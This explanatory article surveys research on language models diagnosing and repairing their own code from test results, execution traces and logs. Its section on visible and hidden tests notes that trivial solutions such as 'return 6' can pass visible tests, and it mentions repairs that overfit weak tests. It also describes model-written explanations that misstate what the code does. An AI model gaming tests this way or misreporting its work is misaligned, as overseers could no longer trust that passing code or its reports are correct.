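# Can language models diagnose faults in their own code from test results and runtime logs?

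## What a model can learn from running its own code

Programs written by language models often contain mistakes, which people usually find by running the code. A run might stop with an error at line 12, or return 4 when the right answer is 6. Since about 2023, many researchers have given such results back to the model that wrote the program and asked it to explain what went wrong and fix it. They disagree about how far to trust the model's explanation, and about whether the explanation is what makes the corrected program better.

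Software engineers distinguish a *fault*, the mistake in the code, from a *failure*, the wrong behaviour that the mistake causes when the program runs. A *self-diagnosis* is a model's statement of what is wrong in code it wrote, and where. *Self-repair* is the wider loop in which a model learns that its program failed and writes a corrected version. A model can fix its code without diagnosing the fault correctly, or write a bad repair despite a correct diagnosis, so success at one task is only weak evidence of success at the other.

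### The repair loop

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides the self-repair loop into four stages. The loop starts from a specification, which consists of a task description and a set of unit tests. Each test calls the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the correct output.

1. The model reads the specification and writes a program.
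2. A computer runs the program on the tests. If every test passes, the loop ends; if not, the computer returns an error message.
3. The model reads the specification, the program and the message, and writes a short explanation of the failure.
4. The model reads all of that together with its explanation, and writes a new program.

Write $\psi$ for the specification, $p$ for the failed program, $e$ for the error message, $f$ for the explanation and $r$ for the repaired program. Stages 3 and 4 are then

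$$f \sim M_F(\psi; p; e), \qquad r \sim M_P(\psi; p; e; f)$$

where $M_F$ is the model that explains, $M_P$ the model that programs, and the sign $\sim$ means that the same input can give a different text each time. In self-repair proper, $M_F$ and $M_P$ are one model, which can write the explanation and the new program in a single reply. Keeping $f$ as a separate term is still useful. An experimenter can swap the model's explanation for one by a stronger model or a person, leave everything else alone, and see how much the repairs improve.

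Stage 2 depends on an *oracle*, which is whatever supplies the correct output. It may be a person, a trusted reference program or a worked example in the task. Good oracles are hard to find, and *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a review of 102 studies, lists the oracle problem among the field's open challenges. Some versions of the loop don't use an oracle. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied its method to database queries that had no tests. The model explains its query and compares the explanation with the question, and the loop stops when the model judges the query correct or runs out of turns.

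### A program that adds the wrong numbers

Take a small task: return the sum of the even numbers in a list. A model writes this Python program.

```python
1  def sum_even(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for n in numbers:
4          if n % 2 == 1:
5              total += n
6      return total
```

The test `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6` checks that the function returns the sum of the even numbers, 2 and 4. `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, which is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Line 4 checks for the wrong remainder, so the program adds 1 and 3 and returns 4. The fault is one character in line 4, and the failure is the incorrect result, 4.

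*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) uses the same mistake to explain how an *assertion failure* differs from a crash. In an assertion failure, the program runs to the end but returns a value other than the one the test expects. Adding up odd numbers is legal in Python, so only the expected value, 6, shows that `sum_even` is wrong to do it.

The interpreter (the software that executes Python) can detect a crash without information about the program's purpose or expected output. If line 6 read `return totl`, the interpreter would stop there and report that no variable has that name. The reported line is not always the faulty one. If line 2 set `total` to `None`, Python's marker for "no value", the program would stop at line 5, where it adds a number to `total`. The traceback, the interpreter's record of where execution stopped, would still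 point to a line in the program, a few lines from the mistake. When an assertion fails, the traceback points to the line of the test, wherever in the program the fault lies.

In an older account that Adnan and Kuhn borrow, a faulty line causes a wrong output only if the line executes, it corrupts a value, and the corrupted value reaches the output. In the example, line 4 executes with `n` equal to 1 and wrongly accepts it, so the total becomes 1 when it should still be 0, and the error reaches the output. With the list `[1, 3, 4]`, the error would disappear by the end because the odd numbers and the even numbers both add up to 4, so a test with that list would pass despite the fault.

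Programs that still fail after a repair loop also tend to fail on assertions. Adnan and Kuhn tested four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of programming tasks, allowing up to five rounds of repair. Of the programs that still failed, 79% to 100% failed on an assertion, depending on the task set.

### Verdict, message and trace

After a failed test, the model may receive varying amounts of information about the run. The simplest evidence is the *verdict* that the test failed. A fuller message adds the values, such as that for the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]` the expected output was 6 and the program returned 4. The most detailed evidence is an *execution trace*, a record of the values the program's variables took at each step of an actual run. The code below shows the trace of the failing run as comments, in a format similar to Adnan and Kuhn's.

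```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0             # total: 0
    for n in numbers:     # n: 1, 2, 3, 4
        if n % 2 == 1:    # True, False, True, False
            total += n    # total: 1, 4
    return total          # returns 4
```

A reader who knows the task can see from the fourth line that the condition holds for 1 and 3 and fails for 2 and 4, the reverse of what the task requires. With only the message containing 6 and 4, the reader has to work that out, and the verdict alone could result from a fault anywhere in the code. Each grade of feedback includes the information in the one below it, because the trace ends in the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected one gives the verdict.

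Researchers obtain traces in several ways. In *Debug like a Human*, Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) split the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one way in and one way out, and record every variable after each block. In *Planning-Driven Programming*, Lei, Chang and colleagues (2024) have the model add print statements to its program and then run it, which produces the kind of log human programmers use. The length of traces is a practical problem, because a loop over a million items leaves a million entries. Zhong and colleagues give the model only a sample of the blocks, and Adnan and Kuhn keep only the first four and last two values of any sequence longer than six.

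### What the run shows and what the model says about it

Verdicts, returned values, traces and logs come from the machine that ran the program. A model's statements about them are a different kind of evidence, even when they look the same on the page. Asked about the failing test, a model might produce any of these:

- a *test explanation*, an account of what the test expects and why: the even numbers in the list are 2 and 4, and they add up to 6;
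- an *output explanation*, an account of why the program produces its output: the condition lets 1 and 3 through, and they add up to 4;
- a diagnosis: line 4 selects odd numbers and should compare the remainder with 0;
- a report on its work: the condition is corrected and the test now passes.

All four are right here, except perhaps the last, which nobody can judge without rerunning the test. But suppose the model is asked what its program does and replies that the loop picks out 2 and 4, adds them and returns 6. The run returned 4. The reply correctly describes the program the task calls for, but not the one the model wrote. This mistake is easy to make because the word "even" appears in both the task and the function's name, and only a single digit in line 4 shows that the code does something else. Someone who read only the reply would conclude that the code is fine and might look for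 a mistake in the test.

The same difference is easy to miss when a paper uses the word "trace". In one variant of their method, Chen and colleagues ask the model to go through the execution line by line, and they call the result an execution trace. The model writes every step without access to the real intermediate values. A *model-written trace* of `sum_even` could contain the line "`n` is 2, the condition holds, `total` becomes 2", and the procedure would not catch it if it were false.

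### Noticing, locating, explaining and repairing

"Debugging" covers at least four tasks: noticing that code is wrong, locating the fault, explaining it, and repairing it. *COAST* (2024) introduced DEBUGEVAL, a benchmark that scores several of these separately. A model must pick the faulty program from a pair, choose the faulty line from a list, identify the bug, and write a correction. Most experiments measure only repair, and Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* that this mixes up finding a fault with writing a patch. A model can produce a correct program with only a vague idea of where the fault was.

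A model that knows only that the test for `sum_even` failed can replace the body of the function with `return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`. The new version passes the test, which shows that the model can solve the task but is little evidence that it found the fault in line 4. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured how common this is. Models such as GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking produced programs that passed the tests more than 76% of the time, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the instructions asked for minimal changes to single-line bugs.

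Locating a fault, measured by itself, looks close to solved for short programs. Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to LeetCode problems, which are exercises like those used in job interviews. One of their fault types changes a number in the code by one, which is the fault in `sum_even`. Agents built on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 named the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases from the task description and the code alone, without running anything. However, the prompt stated that the program contained one bug, so the agents did not have to notice that something was wrong. The faults were also planted in otherwise correct reference code, and a model that has misunderstood a task may not find its own mistake as easily.

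Noticing faults without a test is hard because a model must also accept correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models from 2024 and 2025 a task and a program, with no test results. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected 70.7% of the correct programs in one set of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0%. When the models rightly rejected faulty code, they described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The gap between describing symptoms and identifying bugs is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In the example that Jin and Chen print, the model points to the faulty loop condition and says what it should be, but is still marked wrong because it labels the bug "missing logic" instead of "value misuse".

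A model can also be good at repairing faults but poor at noticing them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write programs for games and office tasks, along with checks meant to raise an alarm when a program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed. With Codex, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of five domains. When the same agent was called back anyway, without being told about the change, it repaired 69 of 77 unnoticed failures in the game Seaquest and all 92 in two other domains. Much of the gap seems to come from the instructions. When Codex was told that only its checks would call it back, it missed 6% of failures with new Seaquest programs instead of 69%.

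### Visible and hidden tests

A program consisting only of `return 6` passes the test for `sum_even`. To catch such solutions, experimenters divide the tests into *visible tests*, which the model can see along with their results while it works, and *hidden tests*, which they use to judge the final program. A hidden test with the list `[2, 2]` would expose `return 6`. Zhong and colleagues write a task as a triple $(Q, T_v, T_h)$ of the description, the visible tests and the hidden tests.

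The division varies from study to study, even on the same tasks. Olausson and colleagues give the loop all the tests, as do Adnan and Kuhn on two of their three benchmarks. Scores from such a loop count programs that pass tests the model has already seen fail, so they are not directly comparable with scores on hidden tests. Four benchmarks supply most of the tasks:

- HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
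- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers with three tests each, of which repair studies usually show the model one.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can leave out those a model may have met in training.
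- BigCodeBench, as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes it, has 1,140 tasks that call on more than 100 popular Python libraries.

Some of these benchmarks are now too easy for current models. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP but remain far below the human baseline of 97% on BigCodeBench. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) uses extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and version 6 of LiveCodeBench, only for comparison with earlier work. Many of the controlled experiments on self-repair used these benchmarks with models that still failed often enough to have something to repair, so their percentages apply to those models and not necessarily to current ones.

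### Three views of self-diagnosis

The optimistic view is that a model can diagnose its own faults once it sees what happened when the program ran. Chen and colleagues compare this to rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a mistake by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck.

Sceptics hold that most of the gain comes from using tests to pick out working programs and from the extra attempts the loop allows. Like Olausson and colleagues, they ask whether the model would have done as well by discarding the failed program and using the same compute to write new ones.

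In another approach, the model explains what the test expects and, separately, what the program does. The step where the two explanations differ identifies the suspect code. Lei and colleagues use a similar method, which compares the model's own worked solution of a test with the values from a real run.

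## The case that models can diagnose their own faults once they see the run

The optimistic view goes back to Self-Debugging, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier systems repaired code with a specially trained model or with human-written criticism. Self-Debugging prompts an ordinary model with a few worked examples, and the model writes the criticism itself.

The strongest form of the argument is that a model that writes a faulty program has often understood the task but made a mistake in turning it into code. Rereading the program may not reveal the mistake, but values from a run show where the code departs from what the model intended. The model can then find the faulty line by reading carefully, which Daxerer and colleagues found current models do very well on short programs with planted faults. If the argument is right, models should repair more programs as they see more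 of the run, and fewer when an experimenter withholds it.

### Explaining code to a rubber duck

One turn of Self-Debugging has three steps. In *generation*, the model writes a program. In *explanation*, it describes the program line by line or works through what the program would do with a sample input. In *feedback*, either tests or the model check the program, and if it fails, the next turn begins. The loop stops when the program passes or after ten turns, although most successful repairs took no more than three.

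Explaining code line by line to a rubber duck can help a programmer even though the duck gives no advice, because a plain statement of what a line does is easier to compare with the task than the line itself. Chen and colleagues hoped that explaining code would help models in the same way. By 2023 models could describe code well, but nobody had shown that they could usefully criticise it. The method therefore asks the model to describe the code, and comparing that description with the task is supposed to reveal the error.

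Their procedure for database queries shows the idea most clearly, because the tasks had no tests. The tasks come from Spider, a benchmark in which the model must turn questions about databases into queries in SQL, the standard database language. One example in the prompt asks for the names of customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped".

1. The model explains the question. The answer should be one column, with the names of customers who have both statuses.
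2. The computer executes the query, and the model explains it clause by clause, with up to two rows of the result in view. The query joins its two conditions with `OR`, so the explanation comes out as customers who have either status.
3. The model compares the two explanations. They differ, so it judges the query wrong and writes another.

The second query replaces `OR` with `AND`. It fails too, because the database checks one order at a time and no order has two statuses. The query returns an empty table, and the model explains that this is because the conditions exclude each other. The third query collects two lists of customers and keeps the names that appear in both. The model's explanation of this query matches the question, and the loop ends.

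Chen and colleagues also show a repair from the benchmark itself. The task was to find countries where English and French are official languages, but the model's query returned every country where both languages were listed. The model's explanation of the query omitted the word "official", and its revised query added the missing condition. This counts as full self-diagnosis because the model had no test or error message to work from.

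With Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, the procedure raised accuracy on Spider from 81.3% to 84.1%, and by 9 points on the hardest questions. The gain appeared only when the model explained its queries, which it did with rows of the result in view. When it judged them without explaining them, accuracy stayed at 81.3%. The other three models gained far less. GPT-4 went from 73.2% to 73.6%, and explanation added nothing for GPT-3.5 or the open model StarCoder. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 follows worked examples less closely than Codex does, which would make its small gain a weakness of the prompt more than of the model.

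### How much of the gain belongs to the explanation

Where tests exist, a model can use the results to judge whether its code is correct. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding other information, one piece at a time, on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of 560 C++ functions to translate into Python. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In each of the last two columns, the model received one other kind of information besides the test results.

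| Model and tasks | Start | Verdict only | Test results | With explanation | With model-written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Telling GPT-4 only that its program was wrong raised its MBPP score by 6 points. Adding the test results raised it another 1.8, and adding the explanation lowered it by 0.2. For Codex on TransCoder, the gains were 8.9 points from the verdict alone, 2.3 more from the test results and 0.9 more from the explanation. Across all four models and both sets of tasks, adding an explanation to the test results never raised the score by more than 2 points. A model-written trace lowered the score as often as it raised it. It lowered Codex's TransCoder score by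 3.7 points, which can happen when a model wrongly predicts a step of the run.

The strongest evidence for this case is GPT-4's performance on TransCoder. Telling the model only whether its code was correct raised its score by 3.6 points, and showing it the test results added another 7.9, so most of the gain came from the values produced by the run. However, all ten tests for each TransCoder task were visible. On MBPP, where two of the three tests were hidden, the test results added much less.

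Of GPT-4's successful repairs on MBPP, 69% corrected a wrong output, which is harder than fixing a crash, and the rest fixed a crash. But some of the repairs needed little diagnosis. More than 10% of the initial MBPP programs needed only a change in the order or type of the function's arguments, which a visible test shows.

Chen and colleagues then stopped executing the code, so the model had to judge for itself whether its program was right. GPT-4's score on MBPP still rose from 72.8% to 76.0%, with or without an explanation, a little under half of its gain with test results. On TransCoder, GPT-3.5 did not improve and GPT-4 gained about one point. Both models tended to be too confident in their first programs.

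Codex behaved differently. Its score on MBPP fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged its programs and rewrote the ones it rejected. The score rose to 64.4% when Codex explained the code first, and to 66.2% when it wrote a trace first. Together with the Spider results, this suggests that explaining code helps a model notice that something is wrong, but adds little once a test has shown whether the code works.

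These scores count repaired programs, so they don't measure how often the explanations were correct. Chen and colleagues report a preliminary finding that repairs were no better when the model's feedback named its semantic errors than when it gave a line-by-line description. This finding weakens the optimistic view, at least for the models of 2023.

### Real values, block by block

If the weak point of Self-Debugging is that the model imagines the run, the obvious remedy is to show it the real one. LDB, the debugger that Zhong and colleagues built in 2024, does this for each basic block in the execution of a failed test. The model receives the block together with the variables' values before and after it, and returns a judgement and a reason:

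$$(V_{i-1}, B_i, V_i) \rightarrow (D_i, E_i)$$

Here $B_i$ is the $i$-th block that ran, $V_{i-1}$ and $V_i$ are the values recorded before and after it, $D_i$ is true or false, and $E_i$ is the explanation. In `sum_even`, the line `total += n` forms one block. The first time it runs, `n` is 1 and `total` goes from 0 to 1. The model only has to decide whether a program that sums even numbers should have just added a 1. It then rewrites the program given all its judgements, and the cycle repeats until the visible tests pass or ten rounds are complete.

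In one of the printed cases, GPT-3.5 had written a program for a HumanEval task to check that a list is in ascending order and that no number occurs more than twice. The program rejected lists in which any number occurred more than once. The model judged the first five blocks of the program correct and the sixth wrong, and it correctly proposed changing `> 1` to `> 2`.

LDB raised GPT-3.5's score from 73.8% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 67.6% to 76.0% on MBPP. Starting from the same programs, the better of Chen and colleagues' two explanation methods reached 81.1% and 74.4%. Zhong and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and StarCoder on HumanEval, MBPP and TransCoder, and LDB scored higher in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. This consistency is some evidence that LDB is better, but the margins are small, since 1.8 points on HumanEval is a difference of three problems.

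Two further results are better evidence that the recorded values mattered. Self-Debugging stopped improving after two or three rounds, at about the same point as a method that drew new programs until one passed the visible tests, while LDB kept improving up to the tenth round. GPT-3.5 with LDB also improved programs written by stronger systems, raising GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 87.2% to 89.6% and that of Reflexion, an agent that keeps notes on its failures, from 91.5% to 95.1%. GPT-3.5 was the weaker programmer, so it probably needed the values to repair their faults, although some repairs over ten rounds may have been luck. Because GPT-3.5 had not written those programs, this second result is evidence about diagnosis in general.

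The model did worse when Zhong and colleagues recorded values after every line than when they recorded them after every block, perhaps because a single line means little by itself. When they recorded values only for whole functions, the model needed about eight rounds per program. LDB also depends on a correct test, and Zhong and colleagues leave open whether a model could find a fault from the values without knowing that the final result was wrong.

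### A model at the controls of a debugger

LDB records only what was chosen in advance. A human programmer would use a debugger, which pauses a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and lets the user inspect and change its variables. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model that control. One agent, the inspector, can set a breakpoint, continue or restart the run, and execute any code inside the paused program. Once it has enough information, it writes a report that names the root cause and proposes a repair. A second agent writes the new program from the report and runs the tests. If they fail, the inspector resumes debugging.

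The inspector can also test a diagnosis before anyone edits the program. With `sum_even`, it could pause at line 4 and rerun the loop inside the paused program with the condition changed to `n % 2 == 0`. A total of 6 would support the diagnosis that the condition is at fault, and a wrong total would refute it with little effort. Self-Debugging and LDB have no such step, so they can check a diagnosis only by writing and testing a whole new program.

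Wang and colleagues collected faulty programs that Qwen2.5-Max, a model from Alibaba, had written for BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. They removed trivial syntax errors and faults that only hidden tests would catch, which left 607 programs from BigCodeBench and 151 from LiveCodeBench. The same model then had five attempts to repair each one. The table gives the percentage repaired.

| Method | What the model works from | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
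|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | No values from inside the run | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Rubber duck | Its own line-by-line explanation | 57.0 | 5.3 |
| Imagined run | A model-written trace | 58.3 | 6.6 |
| LDB, by block | Recorded values | 64.6 | 7.9 |
| InspectCoder | A debugger | 67.9 | 12.6 |

The methods rank in the order the optimists would predict. However, the tests' error messages could account for much of the jump from 8.7% to 57.0%, because the rubber-duck method used them as well as explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the plain retry as having no dynamic information. The jump is far larger than anything in Chen and colleagues' tables, but it may not show a large effect of explanation. Moving from an imagined run to recorded values adds about 6 points on BigCodeBench, and this gain is easier to interpret. On LiveCodeBench, the whole ranking depends on a small number of repaired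 programs, with InspectCoder repairing 19 of the 151 and LDB 12.

Wang and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Without the debugger, the repair rate on BigCodeBench fell from 67.9% to 58.9%, about the level of the imagined run. With the debugger but without the software layer that tracks the session and blocks invalid commands, the rate fell to 25.7%, and the model often corrupted the session or repeated the same error. Access to the run helped only when the model could use it competently, which in 2025 took a good deal of engineering.

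On BigCodeBench the model saw all the tests, so a repair could have passed them without being correct. Wang and colleagues checked 43 randomly chosen successful repairs by InspectCoder by hand and judged them all correct. InspectCoder was also faster than LDB, averaging about 122 seconds per program compared with 194, partly because it needed fewer attempts.

### Print statements and a memory of failed repairs

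*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes back to a simpler tool, print statements. One agent adds them to the faulty program at places that seem relevant to the failure. A second reads the resulting log, states the root cause, and writes a repair plan with suggestions for where to print next. A third carries out the plan. The system keeps a record of failed repairs, which the second agent must consult before proposing another. If a repair makes things worse, the system can return to the version that passed the most tests.

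Huang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the strictly positive numbers in a list but checks for `x >= 0`. For the input `[0, 1, -1]`, it returns `[0, 1]` instead of `[1]`. The log shows that the condition held for 0, and the second agent compares this with the word "strictly" in the task and identifies the condition as the fault. Huang and colleagues argue that the error message alone would leave the cause ambiguous. That seems overstated for this example, because the message already shows an unwanted 0 in the output. A log should help more in longer programs, where many steps separate the fault from the result.

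The results fit that expectation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceCoder solved 98.2% of an extended version of HumanEval, compared with 96.3% for Self-Debugging. On ClassEval, where each task requires writing a whole class of interdependent functions, TraceCoder raised the share solved from 38% to 82%, while Self-Debugging reached 61%. With Qwen-Plus on BigCodeBench, TraceCoder's lead was only about one point (71.9% to 71.0%).

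Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench, removing components one after another to estimate how much each contributed. A single attempt solved 53.8% of the tasks, and repairs based on the raw failure messages raised that to 75.1%. An agent that analysed the failure without a runtime log added 3.4 points, and the log added another 10.5, for a final 89.0%. As in Chen and colleagues' tables, most of the gain came with the test feedback and repeated attempts. But the log added three times as much as analysis without one, which is the best single figure in support of the optimistic view.

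This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, and it was scored with the same tests that guided the repairs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can overfit weak tests. To address the concern that TraceCoder simply had more tries, they report that six independent attempts per task, counted as a success if any passed, reached at most 55% on ClassEval. Most of the programs TraceCoder failed to repair on BigCodeBench still returned wrong answers, and fewer crashed or timed out.

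### Seven models and five attempts

These systems need several agents and careful prompts. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested newer models in the simplest loop, where the model receives the task, its failed program and the error message. The seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had one initial attempt and up to four repairs.

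All seven models improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The first two repair attempts produced at least three quarters of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 73% of the HumanEval programs it had first got wrong, and the small Llama model repaired 30%. The small model's result is encouraging because some earlier researchers had found that repair did little for weak models, or even harmed them.

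The repair rate depended on the kind of failure. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of programs that failed on an undefined name, 66% of those with a syntax error and 45% of those with an assertion failure. The error message includes the undefined name, so the model has little left to diagnose. The models did worst on assertion failures, where self-diagnosis would matter most.

Arimbur also tested three repair prompts: a plain request for only a corrected function, a request for a short explanation of the bug first, and a set of questions about what the error meant, what its root cause was and how to fix it. After two repairs, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had gained 6.7 points with the plain prompt, 11.0 with the explanation and 12.2 with the root-cause questions. The gains were 3.7, 6.1 and 7.3 points for Qwen3, and 9.8, 10.4 and 11.6 for the small Llama model.

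Adding an explanation to the test results gained at most 2 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments, whereas adding one to the error message gained 4.3 points for the large Llama model and 2.4 for Qwen3. This is some evidence that self-diagnosis improves as models do. The size of the effect is uncertain because the large Llama model's score before any repair varied between 81.1% and 84.1% from run to run with the same prompt. Its gain from the plain prompt over two repairs also varied, from 6.7 points in this comparison to 8.0 in Arimbur's main experiment.

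Some of the improvement had little to do with faults in code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its first replies mixed reasoning with code in a way that interfered with extracting the answer. For the small Llama model, five fresh attempts worked slightly better than repair.

### Monitoring training runs

Benchmark programs and their logs are short. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November on the company's use of coding agents, gives figures from daily work on much larger programs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems between 1 August and 18 October. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and monitoring one mostly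 means reading its logs and measurements. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The 79% success rate is good evidence that current agents can do useful work with runtime records on a scale far beyond HumanEval, but it is much weaker evidence that they can diagnose faults. An agent can monitor a run successfully by reporting that it has stalled, without knowing why, and on a healthy run the correct report is that nothing is wrong. A single success rate does not separate missed problems from false alarms, or show whether an agent that correctly raised an alarm also explained the fault correctly. Other people or other agents may also have written the code, in which case even a correct explanation is not a self-diagnosis.

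The gap between 79% and 25% also does not prove that agents understand faults better than they write code, because the two kinds of work may differ in length and difficulty, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It similarly warns that this rise does not measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed what they delegated.

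## The case that the gains come from the tests and from extra attempts

A model in a repair loop gets more attempts than a model that writes one program, has tests to pick out any attempt that works, and sees what went wrong. Only the last of these advantages involves diagnosis. Most of the gains in the previous section are differences between the score after repair and the score of the first program, so they include the effects of all three. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 achieved most of its gain on MBPP even when the only feedback was that it must try again.

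To find out fairly whether feedback helps, researchers can compare repair with a control that gives the model the same number of tries and the same tests but no feedback. *Resampling* means discarding a failed program and asking the model for a new one without telling it about the failure. In an *equal-budget comparison*, repair and resampling generate either the same number of programs or the same number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text.

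### The arithmetic of five attempts

Suppose that a fresh program for some task passes the tests with probability 0.2, and that attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of five fresh programs passes is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Now suppose that the model writes one program and, if it fails, repairs it up to four times, and that each repair works with probability 0.15. The probability of success is

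$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.85^4 \approx 0.58$$

The repair loop raises the success rate from 20% for a single attempt to 58%, but resampling would have reached 67% with the same number of programs. Repair does better than resampling only if each repair, made with the failed program and its error in view, succeeds more than 20% of the time, which is the success rate of a fresh attempt.

The tests matter as much as the number of tries. A model that learns nothing from its failures can go from 20% to 67% with five fresh programs and tests to choose among them. Without the tests, someone would have to pick one of the five blindly, and the chance of picking a correct one would still be 20%.

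Real attempts are not independent. Suppose instead that a fresh program succeeds with probability 0.4 on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the other half. The average is still 0.2, but five fresh programs now solve only 46% of the tasks. After one failure, the task is more likely to be one that fresh programs never solve, so a second fresh program succeeds with probability 0.15, and a repair that works 15% of the time would do equally well. Repairs also depend on one another, because each starts from the last failed program and may keep its mistakes. Average success rates therefore can't show which method is better, and researchers have to run both.

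### Self-correction without a judge

The sceptical view draws heavily on a dispute about reasoning problems. By 2023, several groups had reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two of these studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

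When researchers used the correct answers to decide whether GPT-3.5 should revise its response, its score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself, its score fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with this check and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it. Part of the gain on CommonSenseQA required no better reasoning, because learning that a multiple-choice answer is wrong rules out one option.

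Huang and colleagues also argued that a method that uses several replies should be compared with others that use the same number. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated GSM8K problems, using nine replies per problem, solved 83.0% of them. A majority vote over nine independent replies solved 88.2%.

Two of the researchers, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, had also worked on Self-Debugging. The two sets of results are compatible because a code repair loop has tests to check each answer, and the reasoning problems had no such check. The models date from 2023 and the problems were not programming tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about how well current models repair code.

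### The repair tree

Olausson and colleagues ran the first full equal-budget comparison of self-repair for code, using Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They let the loop branch. The model writes $n_p$ initial programs for a task, and for each one that fails it writes $n_{fr}$ replies, each with an explanation and a repaired program. They call the result a *repair tree*. If all the initial programs fail, the tree contains

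$$k = n_p + n_p \times n_{fr}$$

programs, and the fair comparison is with $k$ fresh programs from the same model. To keep costs down, they generated one very large tree per task and drew smaller trees from it at random, 1,000 times for each combination of $n_p$ and $n_{fr}$.

The tasks came from HumanEval and from 300 problems in APPS, a harder collection of interview and competition problems. For a given budget, it was best to write many different first programs and repair each only a few times. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS task and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Writing more first programs makes it more likely that one is nearly right and therefore easier to repair.

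Other combinations gave GPT-4 an advantage of up to 8% on APPS. GPT-3.5 gained a little on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of first programs, but its relative gain reached 34% on the 60 competition-level tasks. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval, and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. These comparisons count programs, which slightly favours repair because the explanations also use tokens, but Olausson and colleagues saw the same overall trends when they counted tokens.

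They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better than generating a fresh program. Models repair their programs more often on easy tasks, but a fresh program is also more likely to work on those tasks. A high repair rate by itself is therefore little evidence that repair was worth the compute.

### Replacing the model's explanation

If repair barely beats resampling, either the model can't explain what is wrong, or it can't turn a good explanation into a working program. To distinguish these possibilities, Olausson and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write explanations for Code Llama, and GPT-4 write them for GPT-3.5. In every pairing, and at every budget they tried, the weaker model did better with these explanations than with its own or with resampling.

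The researchers had no model stronger than GPT-4, so they asked people to explain the faults in its code. Sixteen participants explained 40 failed programs that GPT-4 had written, with two people working on each program. For each program, GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

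| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
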